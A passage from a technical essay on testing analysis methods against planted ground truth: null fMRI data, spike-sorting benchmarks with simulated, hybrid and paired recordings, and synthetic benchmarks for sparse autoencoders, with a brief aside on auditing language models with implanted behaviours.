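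Some of the 2,500 studies' findings would survive a better test, others may be true even though the original data were too weak to establish them, and others are false. In most cases nobody can rerun the analysis to find out, because researchers archived so few of the scans. Eklund and colleagues advised readers to be most sceptical of clusters that had barely reached significance and of studies that used no correction.

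### Flaws in the real null

The permutation test also failed in some cases, mostly in one-sample tests and especially on the scans from Oulu. A one-sample test has only one group, so there are no group labels to shuffle. The permutation test instead reverses the sign of the results for a random selection of people. This assumes that increases and decreases are equally likely if nobody responds to the task. The assumption is false if anything else pushes most people's results in the same direction.

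Eklund and colleagues tried several statistical remedies, including methods that reduce the influence of extreme values and a more detailed correction for head movement, but none worked for all the data. When they mapped the false clusters, they found many near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The signal from this vein correlated with the pretend tasks, even with the randomised timetable. Because the vein sits in the same place in everyone, its signal cancels out when researchers compare two groups but not when they test only one.

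Flandin and Friston were therefore right that the one-sample null data contained a detectable effect, although giving each person a different timetable did not remove it. The Oulu scans had larger voxels than those from the other sites, which probably made this kind of interference stronger. A standard quality check had found no major difference between the sites.

To fix this, the researchers cleaned the scans with a program that separates each one into components and discards those that look like artefacts. The program's standard settings were not enough for the Oulu scans, so the researchers labelled the components of ten Oulu volunteers by hand and retrained the program on them. The permutation test's error rate then fell to about 5 per cent. Cleaning did not fix FSL's ordinary parametric test, which was still affected by the long tail and unequal smoothness.

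Whether to keep the Oulu scans depends partly on the purpose of the test. Eklund and colleagues acknowledged that someone who wants a pure null should leave them out, because they contain a consistent signal. But they expected that much published research relied on scans of similar quality, and a method that fails on the Oulu scans may fail on those too. A simulation would have been a cleaner test because it would not have included the vein, but then nobody would have learned about the problem.

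Real null data can also make a method look better than it is. FLAME1, the FSL method with the low error rates, estimates how much people differ in their response to the task and does not let the estimate fall below zero. In resting scans, nobody responds to the pretend task, so the true value is zero and the estimate can only err upwards, which makes FLAME1 too conservative. Eklund and colleagues also compared random groups of people who had all done the same real task, so people responded but the groups did not differ on average. There, FLAME1 lost its advantage and had about the same false-positive rate as FSL's ordinary method. A network with random weights, a common null for interpretability methods, may lack ordinary variation in a similar way.

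## Spike sorting: known signals added to real recordings

Researchers can use scans of resting brains to measure how often a method reports activity that isn't there, but not how often it misses real activity, because nobody knows what it should have found. In spike sorting, they can measure misses on real data by adding the pulses of an artificial neuron to real recordings. The noise in these hybrid recordings is real, unlike the noise in the fMRI simulations, but researchers still have to choose the pulses.

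### From voltages to neurons

A neuron's pulse, or spike, lasts about a millisecond. Many neuroscientists record spikes with a Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle with 384 recording sites that each take 30,000 readings a second. The sites are about 20 micrometres apart, so one spike usually appears at several of them. Each site also picks up spikes from many neurons. A single wire detects activity up to about 140 micrometres away, according to *From End to End* (Bod, Rokai and colleagues, 2022).

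Spike-sorting programs, or sorters, turn these readings into a list of firing times for each neuron. Yger, Spampinato and colleagues (2018), in *A spike sorting toolbox for up to thousands of electrodes*, describe a sorter called SpyKING CIRCUS, which works roughly as follows:

1. It marks each moment when the voltage at a site dips far below its usual range.
2. It cuts out a few milliseconds of signal around that moment from the nearby sites. This snippet is the spike's waveform.
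3. It groups similar waveforms. Each group's average becomes the template for one presumed neuron, which neuroscientists call a unit.
4. It goes through the recording again, finds the template that fits best, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains.

The last step deals with overlapping spikes. When two neighbouring neurons fire together, their waveforms add up to a shape that may resemble neither, but subtracting one waveform can reveal the other.

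A sorter can also split one neuron into two units or merge two neurons into one unit. Drift makes sorting harder because the probe shifts slightly relative to the brain during a recording, so a neuron's waveform changes shape and moves to different sites.

To score a sorter against a neuron whose spikes are known, researchers find the unit that matches it best and calculate

accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

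Suppose the neuron fired 100 times and the best unit contains 90 spikes, 80 of which coincide with the neuron's. That gives 80 hits, 20 misses and 10 false alarms, so accuracy is 80/110, or 73 per cent. If the sorter instead splits the neuron's 100 spikes into units of 60 and 40, only the larger unit counts, and accuracy is 60 per cent.

The false alarms in this formula are individual spikes wrongly assigned to the unit. A sorter may also output whole units that correspond to no neuron, and the formula does not count those.

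### Three ways to know the answer

| | What the experimenter knows | Known neurons | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Every spike of every neuron | Often hundreds per recording | Computing time, especially for detailed models | Waveforms, noise and firing may be unlike a brain's |
| Hybrid recording | The planted spikes only | About ten per recording | Sorting many recordings repeatedly | The real neurons remain unknown, and the planted ones may be too simple |
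| Paired recording | The spikes of one real neuron | One per recording | Slow, difficult experiments | Few neurons, and only those a second electrode can reach |

For their paired recordings, Yger and colleagues laid mouse retinas on a grid of 252 electrodes and placed a glass pipette against one cell. The pipette recorded that cell's spikes, and the sorter received only the data from the grid. The team used a strain of mice with a retinal disease because the pipette could get through the tissue more easily. Fourteen retinas yielded fewer than 20 neurons. They also used another laboratory's paired recordings of 13 neurons in rat cortex.

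Some spikes are too faint for any sorter to identify reliably. To estimate how much of the error was avoidable, Yger and colleagues trained a classifier on the true spike times and compared its errors with the sorter's. Each error rate below is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. There are more cases than neurons because the team reused some recordings with some of the electrodes removed.

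| Paired recordings | Cases | Sorter's error | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, large spikes | 37 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Retina, small spikes | 22 | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Rat cortex, large spikes | 2 | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Rat cortex, small spikes | 24 | 67.8% | 64.0% |

The sorter did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the correct answers, so most of its errors on rat cortex probably came from faint signals. But a neuroscientist using its output would still have had the wrong spikes. Only two cases from rat cortex were usable, which shows that a paired dataset may contain little evidence about the neurons that matter most.

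### Rankings on simulated and paired recordings

Magland and colleagues built the SpikeForest benchmark to overcome this scarcity by pooling data from eleven laboratories. It had 650 recordings with about 35,000 known neurons. Of these recordings, 174 were paired, not counting versions cut down to a single electrode, so nearly all of the known neurons were simulated. SpikeForest also had one hand-sorted set of recordings, but no hybrids.

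Four of the ten sorters were each among the most accurate on at least six sets of recordings. MountainSort4 did especially well on recordings from one to four electrodes, and IronClust on simulations and on recordings with drift. Kilosort2 was clearly more accurate than the original Kilosort on paired recordings, but on simulations the original found more neurons with an accuracy above 80 per cent, particularly with only four electrodes.

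Tridesclous was among the best sorters on one set of paired retina recordings and two sets of simulations, both generated with the program MEArec, but it was much less accurate on most of the other datasets. A laboratory that tested sorters only with MEArec would have greatly overestimated Tridesclous's overall accuracy.

The type of error also depended on the data. Most sorters had much lower precision than recall on paired recordings, but precision was often higher than recall on simulations. Magland and colleagues took this as a sign that even sophisticated simulations may not reproduce the noise and firing patterns of real recordings. The type of error matters because false-positive spikes can make two unrelated neurons look connected.

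The paired results are shaky. One set had 15 neurons, and only 11 of them produced signals strong enough for any sorter. A single split or merge could shift a sorter's average on that set by five percentage points and change which sorter ranked first.

Several developers used SpikeForest to improve their sorters, so they may have fitted them to the benchmark. Magland and colleagues thought any resulting bias would be small, because it would be hard to tune one group of settings to 650 varied recordings. They expected a larger bias when researchers introduce a sorter and choose the test data themselves.

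### Six sorters on one recording

Most laboratories have no ground truth for their own recordings, but they can run several sorters and compare the results. In *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (2020), Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues ran six sorters on 15 minutes of Neuropixels data from a mouse, then ran them with the same settings on a MEArec simulation of 250 neurons.

| Sorter | Units found in the mouse | Units found in the simulation |
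|---|---|---|
| Tridesclous | 187 | 189 |
| HerdingSpikes2 | 210 | 233 |
| IronClust | 233 | 283 |
| HDSort | 317 | 458 |
| Kilosort2 | 446 | 415 |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 628 | 343 |

To decide whether two sorters had found the same unit in the mouse, the researchers used the accuracy formula with one sorter's unit in place of the truth:

agreement = shared spikes ÷ (spikes in first unit + spikes in second unit − shared spikes)

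If two units have 100 and 90 spikes and share 80 of them, their agreement is 80/110, or 73 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in the accuracy example, but here neither unit is known to be right.

Even with a threshold of 50 per cent, all six sorters agreed on only 33 units. At least two agreed on 263. For four of the six sorters, more than half of the units matched none found by any other sorter. The sorters disagreed similarly on two other recordings, one from another laboratory's Neuropixels probe and one from a retina.

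The mouse recording doesn't show which sorters were wrong. Tridesclous's list of 187 units and SpyKING CIRCUS's list of 628 can't both be complete and correct. But every unit Tridesclous reported might be real, and the hundreds of additional units from SpyKING CIRCUS might be either false positives or real units that Tridesclous missed.

The simulation shows errors that sorters make on simulated data. Kilosort2 detected 245 of the 250 neurons well, but it also reported 147 units that matched no neuron and 21 that duplicated one. Its clean-up step reduced the 147 to 93. HDSort reported more units that matched no neuron than any other sorter. Tridesclous reported very few such units, but it found only 189 units in total, so at least 61 of the 250 neurons had no unit of their own.

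Almost every invented unit was reported by only one sorter. No sorter had more than four that another sorter also reported, whereas most of the real neurons were found by more than one. This suggests that a unit in a real recording can be trusted if a second sorter also finds it. However, when the researchers compared fewer than four sorters, this rule could discard a substantial share of the real neurons because only one sorter had found them.

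To check the rule on the mouse recording, two experts cleaned up Kilosort2's output by hand. They agreed on 226 of 351 units. Of the Kilosort2 units that another sorter had also found, 85 per cent matched the first expert's list and 90 per cent the second's. For units that only Kilosort2 had found, the figures were 19 and 24 per cent. This supports the rule, but the experts were not fully independent, since both had started from Kilosort2's output.

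### How far agreement can be trusted

Some neuroscientists use agreement between spike sorters to decide which neurons to study. *Deltas' and spindles' cross-area synchronization and ripple subtypes* (2026), a study of brain activity during sleep, kept neurons that at least two of six sorters had found. Where no two sorters agreed, the researchers used MountainSort4's results, partly because of its SpikeForest scores. An experienced person then checked the results.

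Agreement is good evidence only if the sorters tend to make different mistakes. *Opening the black box* (2026) points out that almost all modern sorters follow the same sequence of steps, so they may share some mistakes. In the MEArec simulation, the neurons fired independently and the added noise was Gaussian, which left few ways for two sorters to make the same mistake. A real recording may contain an electrical artefact that several sorters misclassify as a neuron.

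The sorters also agreed much more on the simulation than on the mouse recording. All six found the same 139 simulated neurons, compared with 33 units in the mouse. The mouse recording may have contained fewer clear neurons, but it's also likely that the simulation left out some of what made the sorters disagree. If so, the simulation is a doubtful basis for interpreting their disagreements.

Kilosort's developers, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, challenged the simulation more directly in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (2024). They argue that biophysical simulations, which calculate waveforms from detailed models of neurons, produce shapes unlike those of real neurons in the brain, and they attribute the high count of invented units to this mismatch. *Opening the black box* offers a possible reason for the mismatch. Almost all the available models come from experiments on tissue outside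 the body, which may change how neurons behave.

Pachitariu and colleagues built their own simulations from waveforms recorded in living mice. Kilosort4 reported roughly 50 to 100 false units, about as many as the other sorters, and the researchers thought these were probably fragments of real neurons. They counted only units that passed a basic quality check, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 147. They also had an obvious interest in the result. Still, their objection is plausible, so the earlier simulation proves that Kilosort2 was wrong about simulated neurons but doesn't show how many false units it reports in a brain.

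### Planting spikes in a real recording

Hybrid data avoid much of the argument about noise. Alessio Buccino, who led the SpikeInterface study, also led the team behind the most thorough recent hybrid benchmark. In that 2026 work, Buccino and colleagues started with 96 real recordings from two generations of Neuropixels probes. Their program creates an artificial neuron by taking an average waveform from a library, scaling it to a chosen size, and picking random firing times at an average of 15 spikes per second. It then adds a copy of the waveform to the recording at each of those times:

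hybrid(*t*) = recording(*t*) + *w*(*t* − *t*₁) + *w*(*t* − *t*₂) + …

Here *w* is the waveform and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the firing times. The program also estimates how the probe drifted during the recording and moves the planted waveform to match, so that the planted neuron moves with its neighbours.

Everything else in the recording is real, including the electrical noise, the drift, and the tendency of neurons to fire together. A designer would have to understand these features to simulate them, but a hybrid recording contains them even if nobody understands them. A hybrid version of the fMRI tests would similarly have included the long-range correlations that the simulations lacked.

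This advantage lasts only while the planted spikes are a small part of the recording. Buccino and colleagues therefore added ten neurons at a time, or about 150 spikes per second. Adding 500 neurons would make the recording largely artificial, with 7,500 extra spikes per second, many of which would overlap with real spikes or one another. The added spikes could also raise the detection threshold in sorters that calculate it from the recording's usual variation.

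Because each hybrid has so few planted neurons, a benchmark needs many hybrids. The team made five versions of each recording, for a total of 4,800 planted neurons. Comparing two sorters on all of them would have taken about 70 days on a single workstation. Spreading the work over many machines cut this to 14 hours for one type of probe and 12 for the other.

Kilosort4 matched 3,652 of the planted neurons (76 per cent) and Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63 per cent), using a lenient threshold of at least 20 per cent accuracy. Kilosort4's advantage was greatest for faint neurons. On neurons that both sorters found, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of the spikes but also to include slightly more wrong ones. Because of these results, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, where the team works, made Kilosort4 its default sorter.

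This is good evidence that Kilosort2.5 misses neurons that Kilosort4 can find, because the correct answer is known and the recordings are the kind the institute wants to sort. It is weaker evidence that Kilosort4 finds 76 per cent of the real neurons, since that would require the planted neurons to be as easy to find as the real ones.

In its other experiment, the team compressed the recordings to about a seventh of their original size, losing some detail, and ran Kilosort4 again. The number of matched neurons fell from 3,612 to 3,405, and most of the loss in quality was on the newer probes. This experiment depended even less on realism, because its result would mislead only if the planted neurons responded unusually to compression.

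Hybrid recordings can't settle the dispute over Kilosort's false units. If a sorter outputs 300 units and ten match the planted neurons, the other 290 may be real neurons, false units or a mixture. Paired recordings have the same problem. Researchers can count false units only in full simulations, where every neuron is known, but simulations are also the data whose realism is most in doubt.

### Where the planted waveforms come from

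A realistic planted waveform has to come from a real neuron, usually one isolated by sorting a recording. Neurons that sorters can't isolate never supply waveforms, so a benchmark may consist mostly of the kinds of neurons that sorters already handle well.

In their hybrid test, Yger and colleagues ran SpyKING CIRCUS on real recordings, planted some of the templates it had found elsewhere in the data, and ran it again. Its total error was below 5 per cent for spikes clearly above the detection threshold. That is close to its error on large spikes in paired retina recordings, but far below the 68 per cent error on small spikes in rat cortex. The hybrid test was sound for the neurons it contained, but it left out most of the difficult ones.

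Pachitariu and colleagues also added waveforms from the best-isolated neurons to three recordings that they had chosen for their low drift. They had measured the drift with Kilosort2.5, one of the sorters in the comparison. Kilosort4 came first, and most other Kilosort versions also outperformed the non-Kilosort sorters. The developers had therefore used their own software to judge which recordings were easy, although this doesn't prove that the test favoured Kilosort.

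The sorters scored about the same on a full simulation, which used real waveforms with an artificial background, as they did on the hybrids, and they ranked in much the same order. So using a real background made little difference in this test, though the choice of waveforms may have greatly affected the earlier count of invented units. Planting a signal in real data ensures that the background is real, but not that the signal is realistic.

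Drift can introduce another kind of circularity. *Opening the black box* explains that a planted neuron has to follow the estimated drift, so a sorter that estimates drift the same way has an unfair advantage. The comparison of Kilosort2.5 with Kilosort4 is fairly safe from this because the team moved the planted spikes with a separate program, DREDge, and the two sorters take the same basic approach to drift.

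Assumptions about drift can also change which sorter performs best. *KIASORT* (2026) introduces a sorter that tracks each neuron's movement separately. On simulated data, it performed about as well as Kilosort4 when there was no drift or when all neurons drifted together. It outperformed Kilosort4 when neurons drifted by different amounts, and the gap widened as those differences increased. The better sorter for a laboratory therefore depends on how neurons drift in its own recordings.

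*Opening the black box* also introduces a sorter, Lupin, which combines the methods that performed best in tests of each sorting step. Lupin beat Kilosort4 on simulations like those used to choose its methods. Kilosort4, KIASORT and Lupin have thus each come out ahead in tests that their own developers designed. All three results may be correct, but they don't establish a general ranking.

### Testing the hybrids against real neurons

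Buccino and colleagues acknowledge that their planted neurons fire at random and don't follow the activity around them. They also didn't match the waveforms to the brain region of each recording. They say nobody has tested whether more realistic hybrids would change the scores.

The planted neurons' firing rate could also matter. In an early study, *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) simulated recordings from a single electrode and found that sorters correctly identified at most eight to ten neurons when up to 20 were present. In crowded recordings, the sorters were twice as likely to miss neurons that fired rarely. Newer sorters seem less sensitive to firing rate, and Pachitariu and colleagues found that it had little effect on Kilosort4. But a benchmark whose neurons average 15 spikes per second is poorly suited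 to testing whether a sorter misses neurons that fire rarely.

In *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* (2026), Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues provide the best evidence on what the usual benchmarks leave out. They made paired recordings of single neurons in awake mice, with a second electrode close to the cell, whereas earlier tests had relied almost entirely on simulations, anaesthetised animals or tissue outside the body. They conclude that conventional benchmarks probably overestimate how well sorters work in the awake brain.

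Sorters missed a neuron's spikes mainly when it fired a rapid burst that overlapped with other neurons' spikes. They had usually detected the missing spikes but assigned them to other units, and merging units afterwards could not cleanly repair this. About half of the false alarms probably came from overlapping spikes that the sorter had separated wrongly. Such errors can make two neurons' firing falsely appear related, and neuroscientists are often trying to measure such relationships.

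A neuron's waveform can change during a burst, which makes its spikes harder to sort. The planted neurons in the 2026 hybrid benchmark fire at random and repeat one average waveform, adjusted for drift, so the benchmark probably misses much of this difficulty. In 2018, Yger and colleagues had already doubted that artificial spikes reproduced the natural variation in real ones. The remedy is to learn from paired recordings how real neurons burst, and to plant neurons that burst the same way.

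### The same limits in a language model

Like a hybrid recording, a language model with an implanted behaviour has a realistic background. But the implant may be unusually easy to find, especially if its designers chose behaviours that existing tools already detect well. If an auditing tool reports something that nobody implanted, the designers can't assume it is a false alarm, because the original model may really behave that way.

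Implanting a behaviour also disturbs the background more than planting a spike does. Voltages add, so subtracting the planted spikes would restore the original recording exactly, whereas training a behaviour into a model changes weights the model also uses for other things. Designers should therefore compare the model before and after the implant on unrelated tasks, and run the auditing tool on both versions. If the tool reports the same unplanted behaviour in both, the implant didn't create it, though someone still has to check whether it is real.

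## How far the verdict on sparse autoencoders depends on the synthetic data

Test results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have varied at least as much as those for spike sorters. On synthetic activations, SAEs have recovered nearly all the planted features in some tests and almost none in others, depending on how researchers generated the data and trained the SAEs.

### The toy result of 2022

Early evidence was encouraging. For the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture planted 512 features in 256 dimensions. About five were active in a typical sample. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The SAE was very simple, with a single layer and a training penalty on the total size of its activations.

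The sparse autoencoder learned directions that closely matched the planted ones. The researchers measured the match by averaging the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the learned direction nearest to it. They had thought the autoencoder might fail, because many sets of directions could reproduce the samples well.

The SAE recovered the features across an almost tenfold range of penalty weights, and with dictionaries that had up to eight times as many directions as there were features. When the penalty was too small, however, it reconstructed the samples well without recovering the features, so even in this easy case good reconstruction was not evidence of recovery.

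SAEs trained on a small language model behaved differently from those trained on the toy data. The researchers planned to change the toy data until the two sets of results looked more alike.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Conjecture's toy data had only twice as many features as dimensions. SAEs for real models often have at least 32 times as many directions as dimensions, so Korznikov and colleagues used that ratio in their synthetic test of February 2026. They generated each sample **x** with the formula

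**x** = b₁c₁**f**₁ + b₂c₂**f**₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀**f**₃₂₀₀

Each **f** is a random direction in 100 dimensions, b is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and c is the feature's strength, which varies around 1. Features activate independently of each other.

They made two versions of the data, each with about 20 active features per sample. In one, every feature is active in 0.625 per cent of samples. In the other, the rates have a long tail:

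rate = 10ᵘ, with u drawn evenly between −5.5 and −1.2

The most common features are then active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about three per million.

The four SAE architectures in the test differ mainly in how they limit the number of active directions:

- TopK keeps the largest activations in each sample, here 20, and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of samples, so one sample can use more than 20 directions and another fewer.
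- JumpReLU keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns for each direction.
- Matryoshka arranges its directions in nested groups, like Russian dolls, and trains each group to reproduce the samples without the directions outside it. This encourages it to put general features in the smallest group.

Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE the correct number of directions, 3,200, and the correct average number of active ones. The recovery rates below use their 0.8 threshold for cosine similarity.

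| Architecture | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, long-tailed rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

They also measured explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the samples)

Explained variance is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average sample and 1 for one that reconstructs every sample perfectly. The three architectures that failed when the rates were equal still scored about 0.67, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. With long-tailed rates, all four scored about 0.71, so explained variance did not distinguish TopK from the others, even though it had recovered roughly five times as many features.

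The recovered features in the long-tailed test were almost all common ones, so these percentages understate how much of the activity the SAEs captured. With this distribution of rates, the most common fraction *q* of the features accounts for a share of all activity equal to

share = 1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

The most common 7 per cent of features account for half of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. If TopK recovered exactly that 43 per cent, the features it missed would produce only about 1 per cent of the activity. That could be an excellent result for summarising what a model usually represents, but it would be a poor one for finding a rare, dangerous feature.

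### 16,384 features with more structure

SynthSAEBench, also from February 2026, has more dimensions and makes its features depend on one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each sample **a** in 768 dimensions:

**a** = fixed offset + c₁**d**₁ + c₂**d**₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄**d**₁₆₃₈₄

cᵢ = zᵢ × max(0, μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

Here **d** is a feature's direction, z is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, μ is its typical strength (between 4 and 5), σ sets how much the strength varies, and ε is random noise. The program draws correlated random numbers, one for each feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold.

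The program then applies the rules of the feature trees. If several children of one parent are on, it keeps one at random. It also adjusts each child's strength to its parent's:

new strength of child = old strength of child × (strength of parent ÷ parent's average strength)

So a golden retriever feature is stronger when the dog feature is stronger, and never occurs alongside another breed from the same parent.

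Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five architectures, using 15 to 45 active directions per sample. Matryoshka recovered the planted features best, despite poor reconstruction. Its directions also best indicated when a feature was active, with an F1 score of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly to each other and somewhat worse than Matryoshka.

Even 0.88 is below the average F1 of 0.974 that simple linear classifiers reached when trained on correct labels for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs, trained without labels, did not fully recover it.

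The benchmark also revealed a problem with Matching Pursuit, which had the best reconstruction of any architecture but poor recovery and F1 scores. Matching Pursuit takes the direction that best fits the sample, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, much as SpyKING CIRCUS does with the waveforms of neurons.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. More overlap made reconstruction worse for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, whose reconstruction improved while its recovery and F1 scores fell. Matching Pursuit was apparently using the accidental overlaps between features to fit the samples more closely. An experiment on a language model could not have established this, because researchers cannot vary the overlap of the model's features or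 check which ones an SAE has found.

Low recovery is harder to interpret on SynthSAEBench because the benchmark deliberately gives an SAE fewer directions than there are features. An SAE with 4,096 directions can reduce its reconstruction error by using one direction to represent a mixture of features, so some of the shortfall in recovery comes from having too few directions. This cannot explain the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' test, where every SAE had one direction available for each feature.

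The trees also create the dog and golden retriever problem, where an SAE learns one direction for features that occur together. A feature at the bottom of a tree always occurs with its three ancestors. If all four have equal strength, a single direction that combines them has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the bottom feature.

### How much the features interfere

One important difference between the two generators is easy to calculate. Suppose *k* features are active in a space of *n* dimensions, all with strength 1 and with random directions. To read feature 1, we multiply the sample by that feature's direction and add up the results (a dot product):

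**x** · **f**₁ = 1 + **f**₂ · **f**₁ + **f**₃ · **f**₁ + … + **f**ₖ · **f**₁

The 1 is the correct answer, and the other *k* − 1 terms are crosstalk from the other active features. Each term is as likely to be positive as negative and has a variance of 1/*n*. The variances add up, so the typical size of the crosstalk is

crosstalk = √((*k* − 1) ÷ *n*)

| Generator | Active features | Dimensions | Crosstalk |
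|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's toy data | 5 | 256 | √(4/256) = 0.13 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 768 | √(33/768) = 0.21 |
| Korznikov and colleagues' test | 20 | 100 | √(19/100) = 0.44 |

Reading one feature therefore picks up noise equal to about 44 per cent of the feature's size in Korznikov and colleagues' test, and 21 per cent in SynthSAEBench.

The practical difference is larger than the difference between these figures. An inactive feature should read 0, but crosstalk can make it look active. In the 100-dimensional test, about 1.3 per cent of inactive features would read 1 or more by chance, giving roughly 40 false candidates in each sample, twice the number of active features. In SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives about one false candidate in every 60 samples.

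These estimates are for the simplest way of reading a feature. An SAE can learn an encoder direction that differs slightly from its decoder direction, which cancels some of the crosstalk. The actual generators also vary the features' strengths, and SynthSAEBench adjusts its feature directions to move them slightly further apart.

Nobody knows which test's level of crosstalk is closer to a language model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the level in SynthSAEBench by measuring how much each feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour. The average cosine similarity is about 0.15, roughly what they would expect if a model the size of Gemma 2 2B had a billion features. But this average doesn't account for how many features are active at once, which matters more for crosstalk. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would take about 100 equally strong active features to match the crosstalk in SynthSAEBench,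 and about 440 to match the other test.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of SAE tests on real models, reports that researchers usually train SAEs with 20 to 200 active directions. SynthSAEBench looks more realistic by that standard. However, researchers favour that range because it produces directions that people can easily interpret, and the model itself may well have more active features.

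### Two verdicts on Matryoshka

Matryoshka was among the three architectures that failed Korznikov and colleagues' test, but it came first on SynthSAEBench. Higher crosstalk is one possible explanation. Another is that Matryoshka suits data in which some features are more general than others. SynthSAEBench has many such features, while the data in Korznikov and colleagues' test has none.

Neither explanation is enough, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. The table shows the average cosine similarity between planted and learned directions, with each direction matched to its nearest counterpart.

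| Architecture | 20 active directions | 100 active directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it best. Their comparison did not include plain TopK, but it did include JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which both ranked above Matryoshka this time. Both comparisons used the same features, hierarchy and crosstalk, so the difference must come from how the two teams trained or scored the SAEs.

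Training seems the more likely cause. Matryoshka SAEs tend to develop dead directions (ones that almost never activate), especially when few directions are active per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a training term that revives dead directions separately in each nested group, which clearly improved the results. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own, much smaller test. The two teams also matched directions by different rules, which makes the exact scores hard to compare, but the difference in rules seems unlikely to move Matryoshka from the top of this group of methods to the bottom.

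Crosstalk may still partly explain why BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost nothing in the equal-rate test. With 40 false candidates per sample, an SAE can reproduce the data reasonably well in many wrong ways. But TopK recovered 99.9 per cent with the same crosstalk, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every sample makes training less likely to settle on the wrong directions.

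Crosstalk also cannot explain why TopK's recovery fell to 43 per cent when the feature rates became unequal, because the average number of active features hardly changed. The obvious cause is that most features were rare. SynthSAEBench has a much shorter tail, and its rarest features are about 160 times as common as the rarest in the long-tailed test.

A cleaner experiment would change only the number of dimensions in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Raising it from 100 to about 440 would reduce the crosstalk to SynthSAEBench's level. If BatchTopK and JumpReLU then recovered most features, crosstalk would be the main reason they failed at 100 dimensions.

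TopK's success is also hard to interpret. On activations from Gemma, TopK SAEs did only slightly better on the usual metrics than versions with partly random components, so Korznikov and colleagues called TopK's lead on synthetic data an artefact of the simplified setup. Yet TopK also led when they ran it on SynthSAEBench, so if its lead is an artefact, adding correlations and hierarchy to the data was not enough to remove it.

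According to the 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, recovery percentages from different generators, architectures and matching rules do not describe "a common recovery rate". Even with one generator, the best setting can depend on which score is used. On SynthSAEBench, allowing more active directions tends to improve or maintain the match between learned and planted directions, but eventually makes the learned directions worse at indicating when features are active.

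### Testing SAEBench with planted features

In May 2026, David Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check the metrics that researchers rely on when they have no planted answer. Chanin had helped to create both SynthSAEBench and SAEBench, so his audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, was partly a test of his own earlier work. He could test three SAEBench metrics in this way:

- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only a few of the SAE's directions.
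- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that uses gender to predict profession. It removes the SAE directions most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the directions most important for detecting one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms detection of that class more than detection of the others.

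For the synthetic versions, Chanin replaced the concepts with planted features or combinations of them. In the TPP test, for example, the classes were four children of the same parent. He trained 35 SAEs, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and correlated each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by recovery of the planted directions. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed.

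| Metric | Directions used or removed | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing did fairly well, although it was poor at distinguishing between good SAEs. Probes with 16 directions were more than 99 per cent accurate on single features for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

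TPP, with the usual 10 directions, had almost no relation to recovery. The relation was stronger when Chanin tested TPP on rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn, which suggests that TPP was responding to mixtures of features.

SCR looked acceptable with 10 directions, but with 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted answer, using the 4,096 most common features as its directions and giving them their true activations. With 10 directions, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is stronger evidence against SCR than a weak correlation, because none of these SAEs could have learned anything better than the planted answer on this data.

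These results also depend on the generator. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench. SCR's correlation with recovery, using 10 directions, was 0.30 when features were half as common, −0.10 when they were one and a half times as common, and 0.90 when they were much more variable in strength. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are rough, but a researcher who tested SCR only on the last variant would probably have recommended it.

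### The circle between the two benchmarks

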